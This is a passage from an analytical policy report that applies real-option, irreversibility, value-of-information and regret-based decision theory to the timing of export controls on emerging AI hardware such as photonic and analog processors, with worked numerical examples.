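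The running example shows how large the quasi-option value can be. Suppose the chance of a hardware surprise is 20% rather than 5%. Broadening the controls today costs 10 and doing nothing costs 20 on average, so acting now looks right. But suppose the regulator will find out next year, before any harm occurs, whether the surprise is coming. If it waits, it has a 20% chance of paying 10 for the control and otherwise pays nothing, so its average cost is 2. Waiting therefore saves 8 compared with acting today, and this saving is the quasi-option value.

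That saving depends on the news arriving in time. If half of all surprises had already spread by next year, waiting would cost 100 in 10% of cases and 10 in another 10%, or 11 on average, so the regulator should act now.

### How far benefits must exceed costs

A real option is the right, without the duty, to take a costly step later, after learning more. McDonald and Siegel calculated when to use such an option if news arrives continuously. In their basic model, a decider can pay a fixed cost *I* at any time to obtain a project whose benefits are worth *V*. The payment is sunk, meaning that the decider can never recover it. *V* changes by random percentages from moment to moment, a pattern known as geometric Brownian motion. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made this the standard model in their 1994 textbook on investment. The decider should act when

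*V* ≥ β/(β − 1) × *I*, where β = ½ − (*r* − δ)/σ² + √[((*r* − δ)/σ² − ½)² + 2*r*/σ²].

Here *r* is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, the typical size of the yearly percentage changes in *V*. The payout rate δ is the benefit the decision maker gives up by waiting a year, as a share of *V*.

The first part of the formula follows from two conditions. While the decider waits, the option is worth *A* × *V*^β, where *A* is a constant. At the threshold, the option's value must equal the value of acting, *V* − *I*. A small rise in *V* must also add as much to the option's value as to the project's, because otherwise the decider could gain by acting slightly earlier or later. Together, these conditions give β(*V* − *I*)/*V* = 1, which rearranges to the rule above.

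With an interest rate of 4%, a payout rate of 4% and volatility of 20%, *r* − δ is zero and 2*r*/σ² is 2. So β = ½ + √2.25 = 2, and the benefits must be worth twice the cost. McDonald and Siegel reached the same factor with values they considered surprisingly reasonable. In a case where β is also 2 and a project's benefits equal its costs, they found that the option to carry it out is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost, although carrying it out today would gain nothing.

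The factor is sensitive to its inputs, as these calculations at a 4% interest rate show.

| Volatility | Payout rate | β | Benefits needed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 3.37 | 1.42 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 40% | 4% | 1.37 | 3.73 |
| 20% | 2% | 1.41 | 3.41 |
| 20% | 8% | 3.56 | 1.39 |

Waiting is more valuable when volatility is high, because the decision-maker can avoid a larger mistake, and less valuable when the payout rate is high, because each year of delay gives up more. In the running example, a factor of two would raise the probability at which acting now beats waiting from 10% to 20%.

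A regulator should hesitate to adopt that factor. The rule treats the whole cost of acting as sunk, but a government that repeals a control can recover part of that cost. The rule also assumes that a regulator can wait while the benefits grow and still get all of them by acting at the threshold. A control on hardware that has already spread may bring very little benefit.

### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

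Environmental economists face a similar problem. A rule against pollution may force companies to buy equipment they cannot resell, which is a reason to delay. But pollution may also do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early. Pindyck (1998) calls this advantage of an early rule a "sunk benefit" in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad 1996) examines the same tension between emitting less today, in case the damage is irreversible, and spending less on pollution control, in case the spending proves wasted. Pindyck also describes a related model by Kolstad in which faster learning calls for lower emissions now if cleaning up has no sunk cost. If part of the cost is sunk, uncertainty can call for higher or lower emissions.

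Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, describes a government that can spend $2 billion now to end an emission, or decide in ten years. The interest rate is 4%, and the accumulated pollutant decays by 2% a year. Each ton does $20 of damage a year now, but in ten years that will change to $10 or $30, with equal probability. Ending the emission now would prevent damage worth $2.5 billion, so it is justified under ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

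Waiting is slightly better. It saves $1.330 billion by postponing the $2 billion expense and giving the government an even chance of never spending it, while the extra pollution does $1.243 billion of damage. When Pindyck halves the decay rate, the damage from waiting rises to $1.492 billion, and acting now becomes the better choice. Irreversibility only partly explains that change, because a pollutant that lasts longer also does more damage in total.

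Pindyck then considers a government that can recover part of its spending by abandoning the policy after ten years. With his original numbers, acting now is better if the government can recover more than about 75% of that spending. For a hardware control, the recoverable share would depend on how large the costs that end on repeal are compared with those that last.

One of Pindyck's results would mislead a hardware regulator. If the possible future damage per ton changes from $10 or $30 to $0 or $40, the net gain from waiting rises from $0.087 billion to $0.506 billion. The gain rises because the lower damage in the good outcome makes early spending a bigger mistake. The higher damage in the bad outcome doesn't offset this, because the government would end the emission in that case anyway. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". It works because the policy remains effective after the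 bad news arrives. For a hardware regulator, the bad news may be that the hardware has already spread, in which case the size of the bad outcome matters a great deal.

A condition that the economist Larry Epstein published in 1980 helps to show which irreversibility matters more. In Narain and colleagues' version, the decider makes a first choice, receives news and then chooses again. The condition concerns how much doing slightly more at first would improve the best result available later, which depends on what the decider believes after the news. If a graph of this improvement against belief bends downwards (is concave), a decider who expects more informative news should do less now, and if it bends upwards (is convex), the decider should do more. This is because more informative news pushes beliefs towards the extremes, which lowers the average of a concave curve and raises the average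 of a convex one.

Waiting is the better choice in one version of the running example and the worse choice in another. Suppose the chance of a surprise is 20% today, and next year's news will change it to either 0% or 40%, with equal probability.

- **The cost is sunk, but a late control still works.** Having imposed the control early saves the regulator from paying 10 next year, if it would still want the control then. Without news it would want the control for certain, so the saving is 10. With news, it would want the control only half the time, and the average saving is 5. News therefore favours waiting.
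- **The regulator can stop the cost by repealing the control, but a late control is useless.** Keeping an early control next year would cost 10. Without news, it would prevent expected harm of 20, a net gain of 10. With news, the regulator would repeal the control if the chance fell to 0% and keep it if the chance rose to 40%, for a gain of 30. The average gain is 15, so news favours acting now.

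Immersion lithography is closer to the first version. A photonic processor made entirely in China would be closer to the second, if an early control could have delayed it at all. So the chance to learn more is not enough on its own to justify delay.

Economists dispute how often Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result holds for choices of degree, such as how many kinds of device to control. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich found conditions under which better information has the opposite effect, for example when the decision-maker is strongly risk-averse. Narain and colleagues reply that the result can survive even when such conditions fail, and that the true exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* adds that the result holds whenever greater flexibility makes information more valuable to the decision-maker. This debate matters less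 for hardware controls because it assumes that one end of the scale leaves the most choices open, whereas broadening controls can close off markets and waiting can make containment impossible. Of the three choices in the running example, only preparing adds flexibility.

### A surprise that can come in any year

In the cases so far, news about the danger arrives gradually or on a fixed date, but a surprise may come without warning. McDonald and Siegel consider a project whose benefits may drop to zero at an unpredictable moment, making the option worthless. They show that this risk has the same effect as a higher interest rate, so the decider should not wait as long. If the benefits have no trend, a 2% yearly risk lowers the factor of 2 to about 1.8, and a 5% risk lowers it to 1.6. A hardware surprise is worse for a regulator that waits, because it also brings the harm the control was meant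 to prevent.

A simpler model covers the case where the regulator can repeal a control at any time without further loss. Suppose that a surprise arrives with probability λ each year, that the control costs *c* a year, and that a surprise causes an extra loss of *D* if no control is in place. A year of control then prevents an expected loss of λ*D*, so the regulator should act when λ*D* exceeds *c*. No factor of two appears, because imposing a fully reversible control gives up no later choice.

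In the running example, broadening costs 10 over ten years, so *c* is 1, and the avoidable loss *D* is 90. The threshold is 1/90, or about 1.1% a year. The example's chance of about 0.5% a year is too low to justify broadening now. If a late control could prevent half the harm, as in the lithography variant, *D* would be 50 and the threshold 2%.

Suppose broadening also has a sunk cost *K*, for instance because some customers leave permanently. The regulator must count interest on *K*, and it must recover *K* before the surprise arrives and ends the problem. It should therefore act only if λ*D* exceeds *c* + (*r* + λ)*K*, so λ must exceed (*c* + *rK*)/(*D* − *K*). With an interest rate of 4% and a sunk cost of 10, the threshold rises from 1.1% to about 1.8% a year.

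In practice the regulator does not know λ, the yearly rate at which the surprise arrives. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a technology can work, in which case λ is 4%, and a 60% chance that it never will, in which case λ is zero. The average rate is 1.6%, which is above the 1.1% needed to justify a fully reversible control, so the regulator should impose one at once. Each year without a surprise makes it less likely that the technology can work. After about 14 such years, the average rate falls below 1.1%, and the regulator should repeal the control.

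A sunk cost matters much more when λ is uncertain. If the regulator knew that λ was 1.6%, a control would be worth a sunk cost of up to 7.9. When λ is uncertain, the limit is about 2.3, because the technology will probably never work and the regulator expects to repeal the control eventually.

Waiting does not help in this example, even with a sunk cost. The regulator's estimate of the danger falls while no surprise occurs, and the only news that could raise it is the surprise itself, which comes too late. A regulator that learns this way should act now or not at all. The option to wait is valuable only if the estimate can rise before the harm occurs, for instance because a laboratory demonstrates a convincing prototype.

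If the estimate of λ moves randomly by about 20% a year and the whole cost of the control is sunk, the threshold again doubles, to about 2.2% a year, assuming for simplicity that surprises can recur. For the example's costs, the threshold lies between 1.1% and 2.2% a year, depending on how much of the cost is sunk and how the regulator learns. This approach requires at least an average estimate of λ, so a regulator that trusts no estimate needs a worst-case rule instead.

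### Option arguments for and against AI rules

Writers on AI policy have drawn opposite conclusions from the idea of option value. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, a post for AEI, uses it to argue against passing AI bills. Rinehart holds that regulators have a "regulatory real option", meaning they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they see where problems arise. Rinehart argues that writing new rules for every innovation risks getting governance wrong, and that the government can already draw on consumer protection law, powers to recall products and more than 500 federal AI-related regulations, standards and other documents.

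The argument assumes that a mistaken law is hard to undo and that existing law can handle the harm from waiting. That may often be reasonable for domestic uses of AI, but it applies poorly to hardware controls, where existing law is a much weaker fallback. American recall powers would not reach a photonic processor that a Chinese company built for its own use, and for years existing law allowed Chinese companies to rent controlled chips abroad. Rinehart's AEI colleagues Fedasiuk and Torres consider the delay in controlling immersion machines a damaging mistake.

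Rinehart also recognises a cost of waiting that the running example omits. While the government keeps the option to regulate later, the companies it might regulate face uncertainty. If the possibility of broader controls already deters sales, as Crosignani and colleagues suggest, waiting has a cost even when no surprise comes, and broadening the controls now adds less to the total cost.

In *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) of the Harvard Kennedy School use option value to argue for rules that governments can revise. They treat AI regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. But because the possible harm is "near-existential", they also want policymakers to err on the side of caution. The most serious irreversible outcome here is the harm, while governments can revisit regulatory decisions.

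This approach is easier to apply to hardware controls, because the choice to broaden one is an option to expand. But the option to abandon a control may be worth less than it appears, because repeal does not undo every cost. *Radical Optionality* instead urges governments to build strong regulatory institutions now, at taxpayers' expense, while placing only negligible burdens on AI companies.

### Models in which society learns about AI's harms

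Economists have also built formal models of how fast to adopt AI while its dangers remain uncertain. These models concern software more than chips, but the choice is similar, because letting a new device spread is like adopting AI, and a hardware control is an attempt to slow that spread.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, a disaster after which some sectors cannot switch back. Their rule for adoption adds two probabilities to the arrival-rate rule. A sector should adopt the technology only if its yearly gain exceeds the product of four numbers: the chance that a disaster is coming at all, the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, the chance that the sector could not switch back, and the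 loss if it could not.

In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and such a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors that had adopted the technology would then be stuck with it. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so society adopts the technology in more sectors. After 20 such years, the chance has fallen to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology would also do more damage.

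For hardware, Acemoglu and Lensman's model seems to favour broadening controls early and relaxing them if nothing goes wrong. But the planner in the model decides for the whole economy and loses only output by holding a technology back. An American regulator cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from building its own device, and a control can permanently drive business abroad. The disaster's arrival rate is also fixed in the model, whereas a control may prompt foreign research that brings a hardware surprise sooner. A race between states could leave the regulator with no quiet years in which to learn.

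Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In the main model of Gans's (2024) *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, people instead discover harms only by using AI, and wider use reveals them sooner. If society can reverse adoption, it should then adopt AI faster than it would if it could learn nothing, even when it is somewhat pessimistic.

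Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and may do damage of 4, and the next period counts for 90% as much as this one. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if the chance of damage is below 25%. If one period of full use reveals the truth and society can then stop, the limit rises to about 39%. (These figures follow from Gans's payoff equation. The limit printed in his first proposition has a sign error and would give 61%.)

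When adoption is irreversible and a planner learns through use, an optimistic planner should adopt more slowly than it would without learning, while a pessimistic one may want to adopt a little to find out more. If the planner can learn without adopting, which Gans calls "lab learning", irreversibility can only slow adoption, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

New hardware probably involves both kinds of learning. A laboratory can measure a photonic chip's speed, but only use at scale will show whether ordinary AI software runs well on it and whether it can reliably train a large model. Gans's argument for speed applies to use at home but not to exports, because governments can rarely retrieve hardware they have allowed abroad. American data centres could try out a new processor while the government restricts its export, so the regulator would still learn from use. But if the control shrank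 the market so much that the developer gave up, the regulator would lose that source of information.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, let the regulator choose how much to test. A developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or first try it on a limited group of users. Developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society, and the regulator cannot observe exactly what they believe. Taxes based on expected or actual harm therefore fail to produce the right amount of testing. The best policy has two stages. The regulator first allows full release or requires a limited test. After the test, it permits wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. As a real example of limited release, the researchers cite the AI company Anthropic, which restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about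 its risks.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, such testing is valuable when uncertainty is high and release is reversible. In the 2025 version, they assume outright that a developer can reverse the first release and that a withdrawn system does no further harm. These assumptions can nearly hold for a company that runs its software on its own servers, but not for one that has shipped processors to a foreign buyer.

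The two-stage policy could still work for hardware if the test came before export. The regulator might let a maker install its first machines at home, or offer foreign customers revocable remote access, and then decide whether to allow shipments based on how the machines performed. Chipmakers, like AI developers, have private views about their products and reasons to play down the risks, so a required test would be more informative than their forecasts. But the policy only covers makers that are under the regulator's jurisdiction or depend on suppliers that are. A Chinese company with its own factory and equipment could test a processor, improve it and start using it for frontier AI without asking for an American licence.

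## What better forecasts of new hardware are worth

A regulator can pay for information through a test before export, an industry survey, a meeting of engineers or laboratory measurements of foreign chips. The value of information is how much the expected result improves if the regulator learns it before choosing. For a regulator that only wants the lowest average cost, that is also the most it should pay for the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces the concept to work by Robert Schlaifer and Howard Raiffa around 1960, and Probability Management's *The Value of Information in War* credits Ronald Howard of Stanford University with inventing information value theory in 1966.

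In the running example, forecasts are worth much less to a regulator that can prepare than to one that can only act now or wait.

### Perfect foresight

Let *C*(*a*, *s*) be the cost of choice *a* if outcome *s* occurs, and *p*(*s*) the probability of that outcome. Without a forecast, the regulator takes the choice with the lowest average cost. With a perfect forecast, it learns the outcome first and takes the cheapest choice for it. The expected value of perfect information is the difference:

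EVPI = min*ₐ* Σ*ₛ* *p*(*s*) *C*(*a*, *s*) − Σ*ₛ* *p*(*s*) min*ₐ* *C*(*a*, *s*)

At a 5% chance of a hardware surprise, a regulator that can only act now or wait should wait, at an average cost of 5. If it knew whether a surprise was coming, it would do nothing in the 95% of cases without one and impose the control at a cost of 10 in the other 5%, for an average cost of 0.5. Perfect foresight is therefore worth 4.5. A regulator that can also prepare faces an average cost of only 2.5 without any forecast. Perfect foresight is worth only 2.0 to this regulator, because preparation already covers much of the risk that the forecast would remove.

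No real forecast can be worth more than a perfect one. If broadening the controls would cost $1 billion, a regulator that can prepare should spend at most $200 million on forecasts over the ten years.

Foresight is most valuable when two quite different choices look equally good. With only two choices, its value peaks at 9, when the chance of a surprise is 10%. With all three, it peaks at 7, when the chance is 30% and preparing looks as good as acting now.

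### A warning that is sometimes wrong

Real forecasts make mistakes. The expected value of an imperfect signal *x*, which decision analysts call sample information, is

EVSI = min*ₐ* Σ*ₛ* *p*(*s*) *C*(*a*, *s*) − Σ*ₓ* *P*(*x*) min*ₐ* Σ*ₛ* *p*(*s* | *x*) *C*(*a*, *s*)

where *p*(*s* | *x*) is the probability of the outcome after the signal.

Suppose the chance of a surprise is 5%, and a panel of engineers raises an alarm in 80% of cases where a surprise is coming and in 10% of cases where none is. True alarms then make up 4% of all cases and false alarms 9.5%. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a surprise rises to 4/13.5, or about 30%, if the panel raises an alarm, and falls to about 1.2% if it doesn't.

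A regulator that can only act now or wait should act after an alarm and wait if there is none. After an alarm, the chance of a surprise is 30%, and acting now is better than waiting when that chance is above 10%. The regulator then loses 10 in the 13.5% of cases with an alarm and 100 in the 1% of cases where the panel misses a surprise. The average loss falls from 5 to 2.35, so the warning is worth 2.65, even though seven out of ten alarms are false.

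If the regulator can prepare, the same warning is worth only about 0.17. After an alarm, preparing costs 9.9 on average and acting now costs 10, so the regulator prepares, as it would have done anyway. Only silence changes its choice, because at 1.2% waiting is slightly cheaper than preparing. A more accurate panel would help more:

| Surprises caught | False alarms | Chance of a surprise after an alarm | Value with act now and wait only | Value if preparing is possible |
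|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 30% | 2.65 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 5% | 46% | 3.13 | 0.63 |
| 95% | 10% | 33% | 3.33 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 4.50 | 2.00 |

A prepared regulator may gain more from noticing a surprise sooner than from predicting it. A surprise does 20 units of harm before a prepared control takes effect. Halving that harm would lower the average loss by 0.5, which is three times the value of the basic warning.

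Low values like these are common in other fields. Value-of-information studies frequently suggest that more data will not substantially improve the management of wildlife and fisheries, according to Holden, Akinlotan and colleagues (2024), in *Why shouldn't I collect more data?*

### When a forecast is worth nothing

A forecast has no value if the regulator would make the same choice whatever the forecast was. *When do we need more data?* (Canessa, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of managers deciding whether to move 50 rare frogs to a new site that may harbour a deadly fungus. Their test detects 73% of infections and gives a false positive 6% of the time. If the managers put the chance of infection at 50%, the test is worth 10.4 extra frogs after ten years, compared with 17.5 for perfect knowledge. If they put the chance below 6% or above 74%, the test is worth nothing.

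The engineers' warning has similar limits. For a regulator with two choices, it is useless if the initial chance of a surprise is below about 1.4% or above 33%. A warning raises a 1% chance to only 7.5%, so the regulator still waits, and the absence of a warning lowers a 40% chance to 13%, which is still high enough for the regulator to act.

A forecast is also worthless if it arrives too late to allow for the lead time, which runs from the decision to broaden the control until it works in practice. If allies took almost two years to join a control on photonic equipment, as the Dutch government did with immersion machines, a warning would have to come that long before the hardware spread.

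Suppose half of the true alarms come too late for a control to prevent any harm, and the regulator cannot tell which. The warning's value to a regulator with two choices then drops from 2.65 to 0.65. If more than about two-thirds of true alarms come too late, the regulator should ignore every alarm. A forecaster who waits for more certainty before raising an alarm can therefore make the forecast less useful, even if it becomes more accurate.

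### How much the record of past challengers can tell us

All these values depend on the 5%, which can be checked against the history of earlier alternatives to digital silicon. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* describes DNA computers as slow and difficult to connect to conventional machines, analog computers as often incompatible with existing algorithms, and earlier optical computers as never having moved beyond proofs of concept. Lightmatter has an interest in presenting its own photonic processor as the exception, but its account fits the wider history in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026). Analog machines once predicted tides and solved differential equations, but most scientific computing is now digital.

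Suppose we count this as six decades in which no challenger displaced digital silicon. After *n* failures, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a first success in the next decade at 1/(*n* + 2), here 1/8 or 12.5%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting assumption, gives 1/(2*n* + 2), or about 7%. The two estimates fall on either side of the 10% threshold at which acting now beats waiting. The disagreement matters less for a regulator that can prepare, because preparing has the lowest expected loss at 5%, 7% and 12.5%.

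These figures also measure the wrong event. A hardware surprise requires a device that both works and escapes the controls, which makes it less likely than the figures suggest. But the device does not have to displace digital silicon everywhere. Past challengers had to beat the best chips anyone could buy, whereas a Chinese developer under export controls might adopt a device that beats only the chips it can still get.

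Conditions have also changed since the earlier challengers. AI developers once used 32-bit numbers but now accept as few as 4 bits, and analog hardware works much better at low precision. The market for fast matrix multiplication is far larger. The base rate is therefore a reason to doubt both very high and very low estimates, but it is too imprecise to separate 3% from 10%, and the state of the technology is better evidence.

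### Photonic processors: small models and slow prototypes

The processor that Lightmatter presented in *Nature* in April 2025 is among the most advanced photonic machines. Physics World reports that its makers claim the highest level of integration so far in photonic processing. It combines four photonic cores, each handling a 128 × 128 matrix, with two digital control chips made on a 12 nm process. According to *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025), it correctly classified 79.3–79.7% of images on ImageNet, a standard photo-recognition test, and 83.2% of film reviews using a very small version of the language model BERT. It also ran a network that plays Atari games. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* also reports text generation with NanoGPT, a small language model, on a collection of Shakespeare's writing. All of these are demonstrations of inference, the use of a trained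 model, and the models are tiny by frontier standards.

The processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts. If regulators counted those operations as they count a digital chip's, it would score about 1,050 TPP, one-twentieth of the 21,000 threshold in the January 2026 rule. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level above which a since-revoked 2023 US executive order required developers to report, would need about 177,000 of these processors running at full speed for 100 days. They would draw about 14 megawatts, less than the cluster of 20,000 H100s described earlier, so electricity alone would not rule out such a run.

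That estimate leaves out the harder parts of the machine. Lightmatter, a leading developer of photonic processors, calls scalable memory a "significant and unresolved challenge". It says the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips and that it is "fully committed" to doing so, so its commercial effort is going into links between chips rather than into replacing them.

Higher precision also takes more power. A photonic core computes with continuous signals, so converters must translate between these and digital numbers. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) models a converter's power as proportional to 2*ᵇ* × *f*, where *b* is the number of bits and *f* is the operating frequency. Going from 4 to 8 bits at the same frequency multiplies the converter's power by 16. Lightmatter partly avoids this by giving each block of numbers a shared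 scale factor and amplifying the analog signal before converting it, so that the conversion preserves small differences.

Another obstacle is attention, the step in which a language model compares each word with the others. It multiplies two matrices that both change as the model runs, but many photonic designs work best when one matrix stays fixed. For one common design, calculating the settings for a new 12 × 12 matrix takes about 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while light crosses a chip in less than a tenth of a nanosecond. Zhu and colleagues found in their own simulator that a design built for changing matrices was more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200, but they write that it is still unclear when optical computing offers a sustained advantage for a whole system.

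Physical prototypes are further behind. *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence* (Ning, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip that accepts changing matrices. The researchers used it for image classification, medical image analysis and content generation with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Each cell multiplies vectors of only four numbers, and the chip takes 12,500 inputs per second, whereas Zhu and colleagues assume 5 billion in their simulation. The researchers trained the models on conventional computers, simulating the chip's errors, and used the chip only for inference.

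### Can light train a large model?

Developers train neural networks by backpropagation, which passes errors backwards through the network to work out how each weight should change. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) describes training on photonic chips as still challenging, and says backpropagation requires measuring the light throughout the network at every step. Researchers have since made progress, and *Cross-platform frequency-domain physical neural networks with identical models and parameters* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* paper on a photonic chip with on-chip backpropagation. But some new networks are still very small. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) reports 94.49% accuracy on handwritten digits for a network of 1,796 adjustable parameters on a simulated chip.

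In the largest optical training experiment, *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with 1.07 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-2. They multiplied the final error by a fixed random matrix and sent the result to many layers at once, instead of passing errors back layer by layer. A laser, a scattering material and a camera did this multiplication, and conventional electronics did the rest of the computation. Only 330 million parameters received the optical signal directly.

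Training took about 20 hours, compared with two hours for ordinary backpropagation in the same configuration. To keep training that short, the researchers limited the model's context to 24 tokens (words or parts of words) rather than the usual thousand or so, and its dialogue tended to lack logical connections. The optical method did better on climate prediction, with accuracy close to backpropagation's. It was also slightly faster than backpropagation on the largest network in the timing tests, which had 96 layers, taking 13.09 milliseconds per example against 13.39.

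Wang and colleagues showed that optics can help to train a billion-parameter model. A developer cut off from advanced chips would also need to know whether an optical computer can do without graphics processors, and the work did not show that it can.

### Analog memory, brain-inspired chips and noise

An analog in-memory processor stores a network's weights as electrical conductances in a grid of memory devices. When the processor applies the input to the grid as voltages, the currents through the devices add up to the product of the weight matrix and the input in one step. This saves energy because the weights don't have to move between memory and a separate processor.

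The devices differ from one another, drift over time and wear out when rewritten often. Ulmann and colleagues explain that each chip distorts the weights differently, so users cannot simply copy a trained network from one chip to another and have to train or at least adjust it on the chip that will run it. Backpropagation suits this hardware badly, and converting signals between layers can use more resources than the analog computation. An alternative, equilibrium propagation, lets the circuit settle twice, the second time with its output nudged towards the right answer, and changes each weight according to the difference between the two settled states. It tolerates imperfect devices but has yet to replace backpropagation for large models.

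Capacity is improving faster. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026), which a US military research agency funded, reports a design that holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, a model with a trillion weights would need about a fifth of a square metre of silicon. A large data centre could accommodate that much for inference, but training would have to rewrite the weights repeatedly.

Neuromorphic chips take ideas from the brain, such as keeping memory next to computation or processing signals only when something changes. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, describe a test in which 16 cards with IBM's NorthPole chip ran a language model with 3 billion parameters, using less energy and responding faster than graphics processors. Each card has only 192 megabytes of on-chip memory, so holding the weights of a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits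 each would take about 2,600 cards. Training takes much more memory than inference.

Kashif and colleagues argue that thresholds based on operation counts miss such hardware, because brain-inspired chips can compute with occasional electrical spikes rather than steady arithmetic. They may be right about spiking chips, but the NorthPole test used an ordinary transformer with 4-bit numbers, so it is weak evidence that spiking hardware can run frontier models outside the thresholds.

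Thermodynamic processors, which use random electrical noise to sample from probability distributions, are at an earlier stage. Demonstrations up to 2025 relied on small prototypes and simulations. Quantum computers are a different case because they promise speed-ups only for certain problems and many countries already restrict their export, as Dable-Heath (2024) notes in *Emerging Computing Paradigms and Future Security Threats*.

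None of these technologies has trained a frontier model, or anything close to one, without conventional chips. An estimate of 5% over ten years is therefore reasonable for hardware that can do both training and inference. Hardware that can only do inference could come sooner, and it would still weaken the controls. Ulmann and colleagues cite an estimate that inference can account for more than 90% of a model's energy use and cost. If a Chinese developer used 90% of its digital chips for inference and moved all that work to analog processors that cannot train models, it would have ten times as many digital chips for training.

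### Which unknowns to resolve first

A regulator with a small research budget should first study the unknown most likely to change its choice. Suppose a surprise requires a device that can train frontier models, a way to make it with equipment outside the controls, software that runs on it, and makers who can scale up production within ten years. The probabilities below are invented so that they multiply to 5%, and each is conditional on the other requirements being met.

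| Unknown | Chance that the condition is met | Value of knowing, with act now and wait only | Value of knowing, if preparing is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ability | 25% | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Scale-up within ten years | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Software support | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Manufacture outside the controls | 80% | 0 | 0.2 |

If the regulator can only act now or wait, its decision depends only on whether the device can train frontier models. If the device can, the chance of a surprise rises to 20% and the regulator should act. Learning that any other condition is met raises the chance to 10% at most, which is too low to justify acting now. If the regulator can also prepare, each answer is useful only because a "no" saves the 1 it would have spent on preparation.

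Manufacturing should rank higher than it does in the table, because it also determines whether a control could work. Suppose that half of the devices that can escape today's controls could be made entirely with Chinese equipment, and that no American or allied control could stop those, so preparing for them would be a waste. The value of knowing how the device is made then rises from 0.2 to 0.6, while the other values stay the same. The regulator would need to know how the whole device is made, not just its optical parts, because conventional control chips such as Lightmatter's may still depend on restricted equipment.

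Knowing the scale-up time matters more after someone has demonstrated training. Suppose the harm before a prepared control takes effect is 0 if production grows slowly and 40 if it grows fast. If the chance of a surprise is 5%, the regulator should prepare at either speed, so knowing the speed is worth nothing. If the chance is 20%, the regulator should prepare if growth is slow but act now if it is fast, and knowing the speed is worth 0.5.

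Software is the least useful of the four to study in advance. Lightmatter's photonic processor already accepts programs written in PyTorch and TensorFlow, the standard tools for building AI models, although CSIS's photonics analysis lists the lack of operating systems and applications as a barrier. Software for training on such hardware is less mature, but programmers could improve it quickly once a capable device existed. A forecast that software will hold a device back could go out of date in less time than it takes to put a control in place.

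## Choosing without trusted probabilities: regret and worst-case rules

Every calculation so far has needed a probability, or at least an average of several. A regulator may trust none of these probabilities, because the history of earlier challengers to digital silicon is too short to show which is right. Planners call it deep uncertainty when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model or its probabilities.

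Decision theorists have proposed rules for such cases that use only the cost of each choice in each outcome. Under the best known, minimax regret, the regulator in the running example should broaden the controls today. If the chance of a surprise is 5%, however, preparing instead would cost only a quarter as much on average.

### Worst costs and largest regrets

The simplest rule, maximin, is to pick the choice whose worst result is least bad. If *C*(*a*, *s*) is again the cost of choice *a* in outcome *s*, the regulator looks for

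min*ₐ* max*ₛ* *C*(*a*, *s*)

The worst costs are 10 for acting now, 100 for waiting and 31 for preparing, so the regulator should act now.

One more outcome can overturn that result. Suppose a Chinese company might build the new hardware entirely with domestic equipment, so that no American or allied control could stop it. The harm of 100 then occurs whatever the regulator does, and the total loss is 100 from waiting, 101 from preparing and 110 from acting now. These are now the worst losses for the three choices, so the worst-case rule favours waiting by 1. The regulator would give up its protection against every surprise that a control could stop, just to avoid the expense of drafting a rule in the one case where no control works. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, criticise maximin for this kind of result. Similarly, in *Robust Capital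 Budgeting* (2026), a company headquarters that guards against the worst case never funds any project, because each one might turn out to be worthless.

The statistician Leonard Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 and proposed comparing regrets instead. The regret of a choice is the gap between what it costs and what the best choice for that outcome would have cost:

*R*(*a*, *s*) = *C*(*a*, *s*) − min*ᵦ* *C*(*b*, *s*)

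where *b* runs over all the available choices. Minimax regret is the rule of picking the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

| Choice | Cost without a surprise | Cost with a surprise | Regret without a surprise | Regret with a surprise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Prepare | 1 | 31 | 1 | 21 | 21 |

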